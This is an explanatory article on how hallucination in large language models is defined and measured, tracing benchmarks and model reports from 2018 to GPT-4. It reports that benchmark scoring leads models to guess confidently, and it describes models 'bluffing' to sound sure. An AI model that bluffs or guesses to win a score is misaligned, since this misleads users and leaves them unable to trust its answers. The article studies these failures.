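# How hallucination in large language models has been documented and measured

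## What counts as a hallucination and how a rate is calculated

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models (LLMs), which are computer programs that generate text. LLMs sometimes present false or unsupported content as fact, which researchers and developers call hallucination. For example, a chatbot may give the wrong birthday for a living person, cite a court decision that no court ever issued, or summarize an article and include a figure that the article doesn't contain. The companies that build LLMs report on hallucination in research papers and in the safety documents that accompany a model's release. Academics and testing firms have also measured it.

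Hallucination rates from different testers rarely match, because testers count different outputs as hallucinations and divide by different totals. One tester's rate can be five times another's for the same model and the same answers.

### Why fluent text can be false

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the usual way of building a model. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of internet text. Developers then fine-tune it, using human ratings to make it more likely to give the kinds of answers people prefer. The finished model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word, adding one of the likelier ones to the text, and repeating these steps, without checking whether the text is true.

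A model can learn spelling and grammar from examples because they follow patterns, unlike birthdays. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Each answer had the correct form of a date, which a model can learn.

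From this observation the paper derives a lower bound on errors. Take a pretrained model and use it as a classifier: it labels a statement "valid" if the probability it assigns to that statement exceeds a threshold, and "error" otherwise. Test it on a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors. Then

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is erroneous, and err_iiv is the share of test statements that it misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). |V|/|E| is the number of possible valid statements divided by the number of possible erroneous ones. δ measures miscalibration, which Kalai and colleagues argue is small after pretraining. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is small. If the training text never gave the date, the model can classify statements about it little better than chance, so err_iiv approaches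 one half and the bound approaches 100%. An earlier result by Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, is a special case of this bound. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

The bound applies to models before fine-tuning, and a program that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. Finished products could therefore decline to answer more often than they do. Kalai and colleagues blame the scoring of benchmarks, the standard question sets on which developers compete. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a developer who tunes a model for these tests ends up with one that guesses.

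### False about the world, or unsupported by a source

An open-domain hallucination is a false statement about the world that a model makes without a source text to rely on. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. A closed-domain hallucination is content that is not supported by a source text given to the model, even if it is true. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives the example of a summary that includes information missing from the article.

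Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why closed-domain hallucinations must occur, because anyone who can check the output against the source document can also filter out the mistakes. Open-domain questions come with no source document to check against.

Researchers on summarisation had already divided closed-domain hallucinations into two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one cannot be verified from it. Suppose an article reports that a company missed analysts' expectations. A summary saying that the company beat them contains an intrinsic hallucination. If the article gives no headcount, a summary saying that the company has 4,000 employees contains an extrinsic one.

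Later authors kept these terms but changed their definitions. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, a benchmark built mainly at Meta, call an output "intrinsic" if the input contradicts it or fails to support it, and "extrinsic" if it is inconsistent with the model's training data. The invented headcount, which was extrinsic under the older scheme, is therefore intrinsic under theirs. Kalai and colleagues also count contradictions of external reality as extrinsic. In these newer schemes, "intrinsic" roughly corresponds to closed-domain and "extrinsic" to open-domain, whereas in the older scheme both fall within closed-domain.

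### Whether every factual error is a hallucination

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definition of hallucination as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". This fits translation and summarisation, where the model is given a source. When a chatbot answers from memory, there is no source to compare the answer with, and authors have defined hallucination for this case in incompatible ways.

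Bang and colleagues compare a model's output with its training data instead of a source, which lets them separate hallucination from factual error. A model whose training text ends in 2023 will say that Tokyo hosted the latest Summer Olympics. That has been false since Paris 2024, but it agrees with the training data, so they count it as a factual error and not a hallucination. They separate the two because the remedies differ. Training a model to decline when unsure reduces hallucination but adds no knowledge, whereas connecting it to a search engine supplies facts. *Innovation* (2026), a theory paper, takes the idea further. It adopts a mathematical framework from Kalai and Vempala in which truth plays no part, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia.

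It is hard for anyone outside the company to check an answer against the training data, because they would need to know what the data contained. Bang and colleagues address this by drawing their questions from Wikipedia and assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. An answer that matches an old web page in the training data can also still be wrong, and the match doesn't help the user who receives it.

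Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, instead count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model expresses no doubt. A wrong answer such as "I'm not sure, but maybe 1912" doesn't count, because the reader can see that it needs checking. Among 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences, 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. In the team's small survey of 24 first authors, 23 agreed that hallucination and expressed uncertainty should be kept apart, but only four said their own work had done so.

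Liu and colleagues, in a proposal that first appeared in December 2025, try to unify all of these definitions by defining hallucination as inaccurate "world modeling" that the user can observe. A tester must first specify a reference world W (an article, a database, the state of a chessboard), a view V (the part of that world the model can see), and a policy P for settling conflicts between sources. A truth function T then labels each claim in the output true, false or unknown, and the output is a hallucination if at least one claim is false. For example, a model might be given a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and reply that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. That reply is a hallucination if the passage is the reference world, but correct if the real world is.

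The scheme is useful because it makes testers write down choices they had left implicit, but they still have to make those choices. For example, the invented headcount of 4,000 would be classed as "unknown", and so not as a hallucination, unless the tester rules that everything missing from the article is false. Liu and colleagues also want to exclude bluffing, where a model has been rewarded for sounding sure, from hallucination. But their formal definition depends only on the output, and a bluff and a mistaken belief can produce the same sentence.

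Largely the same team turned the definition into a test, *HalluWorld* (2026), which uses simulated worlds so that a program can label every answer. In its simplest setting, a grid of rooms and objects, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an overall hallucination rate of 5.0%. The rate was 0.4% on questions about objects in plain view and 25.3% on questions about what an action would cause. Many people would call errors on the second kind of question reasoning mistakes, but the world-model definition counts them as hallucinations, so the 5.0% includes them.

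### The dispute over the word

Ji and colleagues justified borrowing the term "hallucination" from psychology because a person who hallucinates has an unreal perception that feels real, and hallucinated text likewise seems fluent and grounded when it isn't. OpenAI used the term in its GPT-4 documents, but acknowledged in a footnote that the word may suggest human qualities and give readers a wrong idea of how a model learns.

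Some medical authors prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for false accounts that fill gaps in memory without intent to deceive. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argued that a more precise metaphor would help both researchers and the public. The US standards agency NIST also uses the term. *Confabulation* (2024) lists the reasons for preferring it: the word does not imply that a model has senses, it is more considerate of people with mental illness, and it signals a lack of malice. But the likeness is shallow. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* points out that people and models both fill gaps with coherent stories, but a model does so by predicting words and has no autobiographical memory.

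"Confabulation" has also acquired two nearly opposite technical meanings. Farquhar and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use it for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that fixes which of the likely words the program selects. Their example is a model that sometimes answers a question about a cancer drug's target correctly and sometimes answers the same question incorrectly. Kim and colleagues reserve the word for errors that persist through every rephrasing and every change of settings. Because the cancer-drug model sometimes answers correctly, they would call its error a "semantic illusion" and treat it as a sign that the model has the knowledge.

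A group of philosophers objects to both "hallucination" and "confabulation" because each implies a failed attempt to tell the truth. They call the output "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, partly agrees, arguing that models can make claims without first assessing whether they are true, but that suitable guardrails can prevent this, so whether the label applies depends on how a particular model is built. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reject all three terms, arguing that none of these metaphors improves anyone's understanding of factual mistakes.

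Researchers have not settled on a term. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched fourteen databases for definitions and found no consistent usage. The choice of term matters less for measurement than it might seem. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) observe in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* that users encounter confident falsehoods whatever they are called, and have to decide what to do about them. A tester who switches to "confabulation" still has to specify which outputs count.

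### Model cards and system cards

Developers make that decision for their own products and usually record the results in a model card or system card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), written by a team mostly at Google, proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page record of its purpose, how its developers tested it, how well it performed for different groups of people, and where it should not be used. The team was responding to failures that people discovered only after the systems were in use, such as face recognition that worked badly for darker-skinned women.

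Model cards were intended for readers ranging from engineers choosing a model to policymakers and people affected by a model's decisions. A 2024 review, *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024*, reports a concern that the format serves practitioners and regulators better than the people affected. Two features of the original proposal matter for hallucination. The developer selects the metrics, and Mitchell and colleagues said that companies should not have to reveal proprietary information in a card. Their sample cards covered a smile detector and a filter for toxic comments, and their template has no entry for false statements.

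Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), published with a prototype card for the ranking of posts on Instagram, explained that a product contains more than a model. For example, the same image classifier may do one job in a system that flags harmful content and another in a system that recommends posts. The accompanying paper, *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022), proposed describing a system's components, how they interact and what data they use. OpenAI adopted the name in March 2023 for a long safety report on GPT-4, which lists hallucinations first among twelve risks and also covers usage policies and monitoring for abuse. "System card" has since come to mean a developer's own account of its safety tests and known failures.

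### From counts to rates

Suppose a test has N questions with short, checkable answers. A grader, either a person or another model, marks C responses as correct, W as wrong and A as abstentions, such as "I don't know", so C + W + A = N. Testers can calculate at least five measures from these counts, and they have called more than one of them the "hallucination rate".

Suppose two invented models are each asked 100 questions. Model X answers 80 correctly and 18 incorrectly, and abstains on 2. Model Y answers 30 correctly and 35 incorrectly, and abstains on 35. The table also includes two real models from *HalluLens*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Both were asked 5,000 questions drawn from Wikipedia in a closed-book test, without search or documents. Bang and colleagues published each model's accuracy, refusal rate and share of attempted answers that were wrong. The other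 rows are calculated from those figures.

| Measure | Formula | Model X | Model Y | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | C/N | 80% | 30% | 53% | 18% |
| Error rate | W/N | 18% | 35% | 43% | 19% |
| Wrong among attempted | W/(C+W) | 18% | 54% | 45% | 51% |
| Wrong-when-not-correct rate | W/(W+A) | 90% | 50% | 91% | 23% |
| Net score | (C−W)/N | 62% | −5% | 9% | −1% |

Model X makes about half as many errors as model Y and answers far more questions correctly, but its wrong-when-not-correct rate is 90% against Y's 50%. This rate is the share of the questions a model failed to get right, 20 for X and 70 for Y, that it answered wrongly instead of abstaining. Because the rate ignores correct answers, a model with 99 correct answers and one wrong one would score 100%. The rate is a reasonable measure of a model's tendency to guess, but a poor guide to how often a user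 will encounter a false answer.

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, publishes this ratio as its hallucination rate. *HalluLens* uses nearly the same name for the share of attempted answers that are wrong. Model X therefore has a hallucination rate of 18% by one convention and 90% by the other.

Wrong-among-attempted also has a weakness, since a model that answers only the question it is most sure of, and gets it right, scores a perfect 0%. The net score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones. A guess with probability p of being right adds p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 to the expected net score, so guessing raises that score only when p exceeds one half, whereas it raises expected accuracy whenever p is above zero.

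The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of real models. GPT-4o does better than Claude 3 Haiku on accuracy, wrong-among-attempted rate and net score. Haiku, which declined 64% of the questions, does better on error rate and wrong-when-not-correct rate. A company can publish only the measure that favors its product and still report accurate numbers.

Given N and any two of C, W and A, readers can undo that choice by calculating the third count and then every measure in the table. Accuracy alone is not enough, because a model with 30% accuracy may have answered the other 70% of the questions wrongly or declined to answer all of them. The counts also depend on the grader's rules. If the correct year is 1915, Kim and colleagues would treat "I'm not sure, but maybe 1912" as an expression of uncertainty, while a stricter grader would add it to W.

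The hallucination rate for long answers can be calculated per claim or per response. The claim-level rate is the share of individual factual claims that are false, and the response-level rate is the share of responses that contain at least one false claim. If a model writes ten biographies of 20 claims each, and four of the 200 claims are false, the claim-level rate is 2%. The response-level rate is 40% if the four errors are in different biographies and 10% if they are all in one. The response-level rate also rises with length, even if the claim-level rate stays the same. If each claim has an independent 2% chance of being false, a response of 20 claims has a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of containing at least one false claim, and a response of 50 claims has a 64% chance. A developer whose new model writes longer answers can therefore report a lower claim-level rate even though a larger share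 of the model's responses contain a false claim.

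## From translation errors to the first public chatbot, 2018 to 2022

The term "hallucination" entered research on generated text through machine translation. Liu and colleagues, in their history of its definitions, trace it to Lee and colleagues, who showed in work from 2018 and 2019 that small changes to an input sentence could make a program produce a translation unrelated to that sentence. Other researchers then applied the word to programs that turn tables of data into prose or write summaries. The word had described translations entirely unrelated to their source, but it came to cover summaries with even a single unsupported name.

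### Unsupported content in news summaries

In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues at Google (2020) counted hallucinated summaries. They drew 500 articles at random from a collection of BBC news stories, each with a one-sentence summary by the journalist who wrote the story. Four programs also summarised each article in one sentence. Three trained annotators compared each of the 2,500 summaries with its article and marked any text the article did not support. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three had marked at least one word in common.

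The annotators also sorted the faults into intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent the article, and extrinsic ones, which add information that is not in it. The table gives the share of summaries with each kind.

| Author of the summary | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen, which can copy words from the article | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| TConvS2S, which also uses the article's topics | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% |
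| TranS2S, with no pretraining | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% |
| BertS2S, the same design with pretraining | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% |
| BBC journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |

The journalists had a higher overall hallucination rate than two of the programs. Their sentences were introductions to the articles, so they often contained true details that the article never repeated. The rate therefore measures departure from the source, not falsehood. On intrinsic hallucinations, the journalists had less than half the rate of any program.

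Maynez and colleagues had annotators check the programs' hallucinated summaries against Wikipedia and Google Search to see how much of the added material was true. BertS2S did best, but 73.1% of its summaries contained unsupported content, and all three annotators accepted that content as true in only 7.8% of all its summaries. The team did not check the journalists' summaries because they presumed them to be factual. They also held that a summariser may add background knowledge as long as the result is true, though researchers had no consensus on this.

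The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* describes an earlier study that found hallucinated content in 25% of summaries from three other systems. Because the two studies tested different systems, the gap between 25% and more than 70% doesn't show that the problem had grown.

Developers at the time mostly compared summarisers by ROUGE, an automatic score for how many words and word sequences a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. One article in the study reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. In PtGen's summary, "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected mayor, and the summary scored 45.7 on the single-word version of ROUGE. A wrong name or party lowers the overlap by only a word or two, and the reference summaries themselves often contained details missing from the articles. Across the whole sample,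 the rank correlation between this score and the annotators' judgments of faithfulness was only 0.197, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A classifier that estimated whether the summary followed logically from the article reached 0.431. When the team used this classifier to choose among the four programs' summaries for each article, 31.5% of the chosen summaries were fully supported, compared with 26.9% for BertS2S alone.

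### Warnings and quiz scores for GPT-2 and GPT-3

Summarisation researchers could check a model's output against its source text. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in stages during 2019, could write about anything, and its documents described the risk of falsehood in words but did not measure it. The research paper by Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) reported a score of 55 on CoQA, a set of questions about a supplied document, based on how far the words of the model's answers overlap with those of reference answers. OpenAI's launch post estimated that the model produced "reasonable samples" about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, and did worse on technical ones. The post did not define "reasonable", and a sample could read well and still be false.

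OpenAI warned in the notes published with the code that the models were often inaccurate in subtle ways that a quick read would miss. It went further in the model card, writing that such models "do not distinguish fact from fiction" and that it did not support uses that require the text to be true. Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, reproduces this passage on its GPT-2 page. OpenAI included the warning voluntarily, since Mitchell and colleagues' template for model cards had no entry for false statements. When OpenAI released the largest version, however, it presented the card mainly as a response to bias. None of these documents included an estimate of how often the model stated something false.

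OpenAI measured factual knowledge in GPT-3, a model about a hundred times larger than GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports closed-book tests, in which the model answers from memory. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples in the prompt, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. On WebQuestions, another question set, its score rose from 14.4% with no examples to 41.5% with several. The examples showed the model what kind of question and answer to expect but didn't supply the facts, so many of the failures without examples can't have come from missing knowledge.

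These accuracy figures don't show how GPT-3 failed on the other 28.8% of TriviaQA questions. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) also questioned the figures themselves, because GPT-3 had trained on so much of the internet that it might already have seen most of the TriviaQA test questions with their answers. On WebQuestions and another question set, Natural Questions, GPT-3 did worse than T5, an earlier Google model. OpenAI's model card for GPT-3 warned that the model was not necessarily well calibrated on unfamiliar inputs, so its confidence might not match how often it was right. The card gave no hallucination rate either.

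OpenAI also found that GPT-3's TriviaQA score rose smoothly with model size, and suggested that models keep absorbing knowledge as they grow. If so, larger models should have given fewer false answers.

### TruthfulQA and common misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests for a kind of false answer that larger models might give more often. The paper distinguishes two causes of false answers. A model may not have learned a task well enough from its training text, as when GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1241 and 123 (the right answer is 152,643). Or it may repeat a false claim that people often write, as when GPT-3 said that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues call the second kind of error an "imitative falsehood", a false statement that is likely given the training text. A larger model predicts that text better, so it should make fewer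 errors of the first kind and more of the second.

An invented birthday is the same kind of error as the multiplication mistake, because the training text didn't contain the answer. For the mirror question, the training text did contain an answer, but it was wrong. Bang and colleagues later defined hallucination by comparing output with training data, and their definition would class most imitative falsehoods as factual errors instead. TruthfulQA therefore tests truthfulness but covers only part of what people mean by hallucination, although developers came to cite it as evidence on the whole problem.

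Researchers from Oxford and OpenAI wrote 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and conspiracy theories. They began with questions that some people would answer wrongly, tried them on the largest GPT-3 model, and threw out those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used that experience to write another 380, which they did not test on the model. Typical questions ask whether coughing can stop a heart attack and who really caused 9/11. Each question comes with true and false reference answers and a source.

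The authors graded the answers themselves, without knowing which model had written them. They gave each answer one of 13 labels, each with a fixed truth score between 0 and 1, and counted it as true if it scored at least 0.5. "Mostly true" was worth 0.9 and "mixed true/false" 0.1. "I have no comment" scored 1.0 because it asserts nothing false, as did the uninformative reply "You smash a mirror". A false answer could still fail if it was hedged. One that said "I'm not sure of the exact percentage" before claiming that people use around 10% of their brains scored 0.2, although Kim and colleagues' definition would exempt it as an expression of doubt.

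Because a model could score 100% by never answering, the authors also graded whether each answer was informative. For the human baseline, one person answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested limit of two minutes each. The table divides the answers into three groups and gives the share in each, calculated from the published shares. The first four rows show results with the default prompt, which is a handful of trivia questions with answers.

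| Who answered | True and informative | True but uninformative | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 14.2% | 22.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 19.3% | 12.6% | 68.1% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 19.3% | 4.3% | 76.4% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 18.2% | 2.2% | 79.6% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, "helpful" prompt | 21.4% | 36.7% | 41.9% |
| Human participant | 87% | 7% | 6% |

The percentages in the paper's best-known comparison, 58% for the best model and 94% for a person, are the sums of the first two columns. GPT-3 reached 58% only with the "helpful" prompt, which told it to beware of common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. With the default prompt, it scored about 20%. Most of the gain came from uninformative answers. A version of another model, UnifiedQA, with just 60 million parameters also scored 58.0%, but only 8.0% of its answers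 were both true and informative.

The share of true answers fell from 37.0% for the smallest GPT-3 model to 20.4% for the largest, but only because uninformative true answers became rarer. The share that were both true and informative rose from 14.2% to 18.2%. The smallest model often didn't address the question, while the largest nearly always answered it and usually repeated the myth. This is still a worse result for users, because false answers became more common. Larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version of the test, which ruled out uninformative replies by calculating how much probability the model gave to the true and false reference answers. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, scored 12% below a related model with 125 million, and no model did significantly better than random guessing.

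TruthfulQA used questions selected because GPT-3 had failed them, so odd wording might have caused the failures. To check this, the paper changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, for example by asking where chocolate chip cookies originated instead of fortune cookies. Larger models did better than smaller ones on these versions. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference to the scores, and the GPT-Neo/J family, which was not used to select the questions, also scored lower as model size increased. This is good evidence that much of the problem lay in learned misconceptions, though the tests could not rule out subtler weaknesses.

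Two outside checkers disagreed with the authors' answers on 6% to 7% of the questions they saw. The authors attributed some of this to haste and estimated the real rate of disagreement at 2% to 6%. That is small compared with the gap between GPT-3 and the human participant, but large enough to obscure a small difference between two models.

Grading by hand was expensive, so Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller GPT-3 model to label answers true or false. The labels from this "GPT-judge" matched those of the human graders on 90% to 96% of the answers from the largest model in each family. It was less accurate on long or qualified answers. For instance, it marked the human participant's explanation that the ugly duckling becomes a swan in Andersen's tale as false.

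### Gopher, WebGPT and LaMDA

Developers took up TruthfulQA within months. DeepMind's *Scaling Language Models* (2021) introduced Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. The paper has chapters on toxicity and bias and on dialogue, but none on false statements, and TruthfulQA was one of its few measures of them. In an appendix added after the benchmark's first release, Lin and colleagues collected results for Gopher and for new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Among the largest of these, scores on the multiple-choice version began to rise with size, but very slowly. A straight-line projection for one OpenAI family reached only 48% at 10²⁰ parameters, against 95% for people, although Lin and colleagues expected real progress to be faster. Anthropic's model still did worse at larger sizes until its developers trained it to behave as if it always had a prompt asking for helpful, honest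 and harmless answers. The finding that larger models are less truthful thus held for models that only imitated web text, but it soon no longer applied to the models that companies were building.

OpenAI's WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could use a search engine and read web pages, did best of the new models on written answers. It still fell well short of the human participant, especially on answers that were both true and informative. The acknowledgements in *WebGPT* (2021) credit Dario Amodei, by then the head of Anthropic, with suggesting work on factual inaccuracy.

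TruthfulQA was still in use in 2023, when OpenAI reported a GPT-4 score on it, but it had weaknesses that grew with time. Lin and colleagues had published the questions and answers on the public web, where developers collect training text, so a later model could do well by having memorised them. They had included more than half of the questions because a model from 2020 had failed them. The correct answers to some questions had also changed. For example, the paper's grading guide includes the question of who won the 2024 presidential election, which had no answer in 2021. Lin and colleagues warned that a good score would not show that a model was truthful in a specialised field, in long texts or in extended conversation.

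*Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022) reports that outputs from LaMDA, Google's model for open-ended conversation, were labelled for sensibleness, specificity, interestingness, safety and groundedness. *LaMDA* (2022) defines groundedness as the extent to which a response contains claims that can be "referenced and checked against a known source". Summarisation researchers had also asked whether a source supported a model's output, but LaMDA started without a source document. Google found that making the model larger improved groundedness but left it far below human performance, and that letting the model consult outside tools, such as a search system, could significantly improve it. The score can't be converted into an error rate, because a claim that no rater could trace to a source might still be true.

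### InstructGPT's closed-domain rates

OpenAI first published what it called a hallucination rate in March 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on people's judgments. Contractors wrote example answers and ranked the outputs of early versions. A second model learned to predict the rankings, and InstructGPT learned to produce answers that the second model scored highly. On tasks where the output should contain only information from the input, 21% of InstructGPT's outputs contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

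The figures are the share of responses that were labelled as containing a hallucination by about 40 contractors, whom OpenAI hired through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. For each output, the contractors filled in a form that included eleven yes-or-no labels, one of which was "hallucination". OpenAI selected them largely for their ability to recognise sensitive content, and its criteria did not include skill at checking facts. This matters less than it might, because a contractor could check a summary against the original text.

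The prompts came from customers trying earlier versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that prompts written for InstructGPT probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. They also pooled models of three sizes to get enough data, so 21% is not the rate of any one model. The tasks measured were a small part of what customers did. In one of the training datasets, summarisation made up 4.2% of prompts, questions about a supplied text 2.6% and extraction of information 1.9%. The hallucination rate did not cover questions without a supplied text, which made up 12.4%.

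The team used TruthfulQA to test statements about the world. With the default prompt, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 25.1% for the largest GPT-3 to 68.9% for the largest InstructGPT. According to the appendix on these tests, specially trained models graded the answers. OpenAI's tables put GPT-3's share of true answers at 28.4%, whereas Lin and colleagues' human graders had found 20.4% for a GPT-3 of the same size with essentially the same prompt.

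The tables also show how easily a model could raise its score by abstaining. One large variant of InstructGPT gave true answers 75.5% of the time. When OpenAI instructed it to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain, the figure rose to 94.4%, about the same as Lin and colleagues' human participant. But the share of answers that were both true and informative dropped from 75.2% to 58.8%.

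Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their two tests captured only a small part of truthfulness, and they published examples of InstructGPT's remaining mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model gave an answer that attributed theories to "some experts" and then said no hard evidence supported them. It also gave a long, hedged answer about what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin. The team suspected that this may have been because the contractors were instructed to reward humility about uncertain matters. OpenAI had told the contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness when they labelled training data, but to put truthfulness first in the final evaluation.

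### Galactica and ChatGPT

Meta released Galactica, a model for scientific work, in November 2022. *Galactica* (2022) emphasises the quality of the training text, which was a curated collection of scientific knowledge rather than unfiltered web pages. The paper reports that the model scored 68.2% on a test of equations, against 49.0% for the latest GPT-3, and 20.4% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, against 8.8% for a much larger Google model. Meta opened a public demo but withdrew it within days, after scientists posted authoritative-looking articles and references that Galactica had made up. The equation scores had not shown how the model would behave when a user asked for an article on a topic with little or no literature.

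Two weeks after Galactica's release, on 30 November, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a chatbot fine-tuned from a newer series of models, GPT-3.5. The first limitation listed in OpenAI's launch post was that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". OpenAI said this was hard to fix, partly because the final stage of training had no source of truth. That stage rewarded the kinds of answers that OpenAI's trainers ranked highly, and a trainer who missed an error could rank a convincing wrong answer highly.

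The post gave no rate for these errors, and OpenAI published no technical paper with it. The World Economic Forum (2022) quoted the admission in December, as did Axios' *What ChatGPT can't do* (2023) in January, but its only indication of frequency was the word "sometimes". A post republished by Communications of the ACM noted that more than a million people had used ChatGPT within a few days, and that it made the same kinds of mistakes as its predecessors. The 21% rate that OpenAI had reported for InstructGPT in March could not be applied to ChatGPT, because it described an earlier model working from a supplied text, while people were asking ChatGPT questions that it had to answer from memory.

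## What the GPT-4 report and its rivals disclosed in 2023

OpenAI had launched ChatGPT without saying how often it was wrong. On 14 March 2023 it released a more capable model, GPT-4, with two documents. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* mostly covers exam scores and benchmarks, and the *GPT-4 System Card* covers risks. OpenAI reported in both that GPT-4 hallucinated less than GPT-3.5, but did not estimate how often users would get a false answer. Meta, Anthropic and Google published results on false statements later that year, and each measured something different. These models are long obsolete, so their scores are now useful mainly as a record of what the companies chose to measure.

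### Two tests and two gains

OpenAI's system card defines open-domain and closed-domain hallucination narrowly. An open-domain hallucination is a case where the model "confidently provides false information about the world", so a wrong answer with a hedge might not count. A closed-domain hallucination is extra information that the model makes up after being told to use only the supplied text. Read literally, this definition excludes a summary that contradicts the article, which summarisation researchers had called an intrinsic hallucination. OpenAI didn't publish its graders' instructions, so outsiders couldn't tell how strictly the graders applied the definitions.

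For the open-domain test, OpenAI gathered real-world material flagged as not factual, reviewed it, and produced factual versions where it could. It then compared the models' answers with those versions. The technical report charts accuracy on nine "adversarially-designed" factuality tests, where a perfect score would mean that every answer agreed with a human's ideal response. GPT-4 outscored three earlier versions of ChatGPT in all nine categories, and scored 19 percentage points above the latest GPT-3.5. The system card reports the same 19-point gain in avoiding open-domain hallucinations, so the two documents probably describe the same tests.

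A test built from one model's failures understates that model's accuracy. If two models each answer 80% of questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, a test made up only of questions the first model failed will give the first a score of 0% and the second 80%. OpenAI didn't explain what "adversarially-designed" meant. If it drew its questions from ChatGPT's known failures, then some of the 19 points came from the choice of questions.

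*HALoGEN* (2025), an outside test of 14 models, found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 "comparably factual" on tasks that called for an answer, although GPT-4 was better at declining to answer when it should. Its tasks differed from OpenAI's, so the result doesn't refute the 19-point gain, but it suggests that the gain depended heavily on the questions.

OpenAI measured closed-domain hallucination with human evaluations and by using GPT-4 itself as a classifier. GPT-4 scored 29 points higher than GPT-3.5, but OpenAI didn't give either model's score. If the score was the share of outputs free of made-up content, it could have risen from 70% to 99%, nearly eliminating the problem, or from 40% to 69%, leaving it in almost a third of outputs. A year earlier, OpenAI had disclosed more, publishing hallucination rates for both InstructGPT (21%) and GPT-3 (41%).

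Journalists had only the gains to work with. PC Gamer's *New ChatGPT bot is out, promises to hallucinate less* reported the percentage-point gains as "29% better" and "19% better", but a percentage-point gain is not the same as a percentage improvement. It also took the smaller gain as a sign that GPT-4 was still having trouble with open-domain questions, but the size of a gain doesn't show how many errors remain.

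### How OpenAI trained GPT-4 to hallucinate less

Like InstructGPT, GPT-4 learned from a reward model, a second model that scored its answers. To reduce open-domain hallucinations, OpenAI trained the reward model on ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as not factual and on additional comparisons labelled for this purpose.

For closed-domain hallucinations, GPT-4 generated the training data itself:

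1. GPT-4 answers a prompt.
2. GPT-4 receives the prompt and its answer, with an instruction to list every hallucination. If it finds none, the process moves on.
3. GPT-4 rewrites the answer without the hallucinations on the list.
4. GPT-4 checks the new answer in the same way. If it finds nothing, OpenAI keeps the old and new answers as a pair. Otherwise the process repeats, up to five times.

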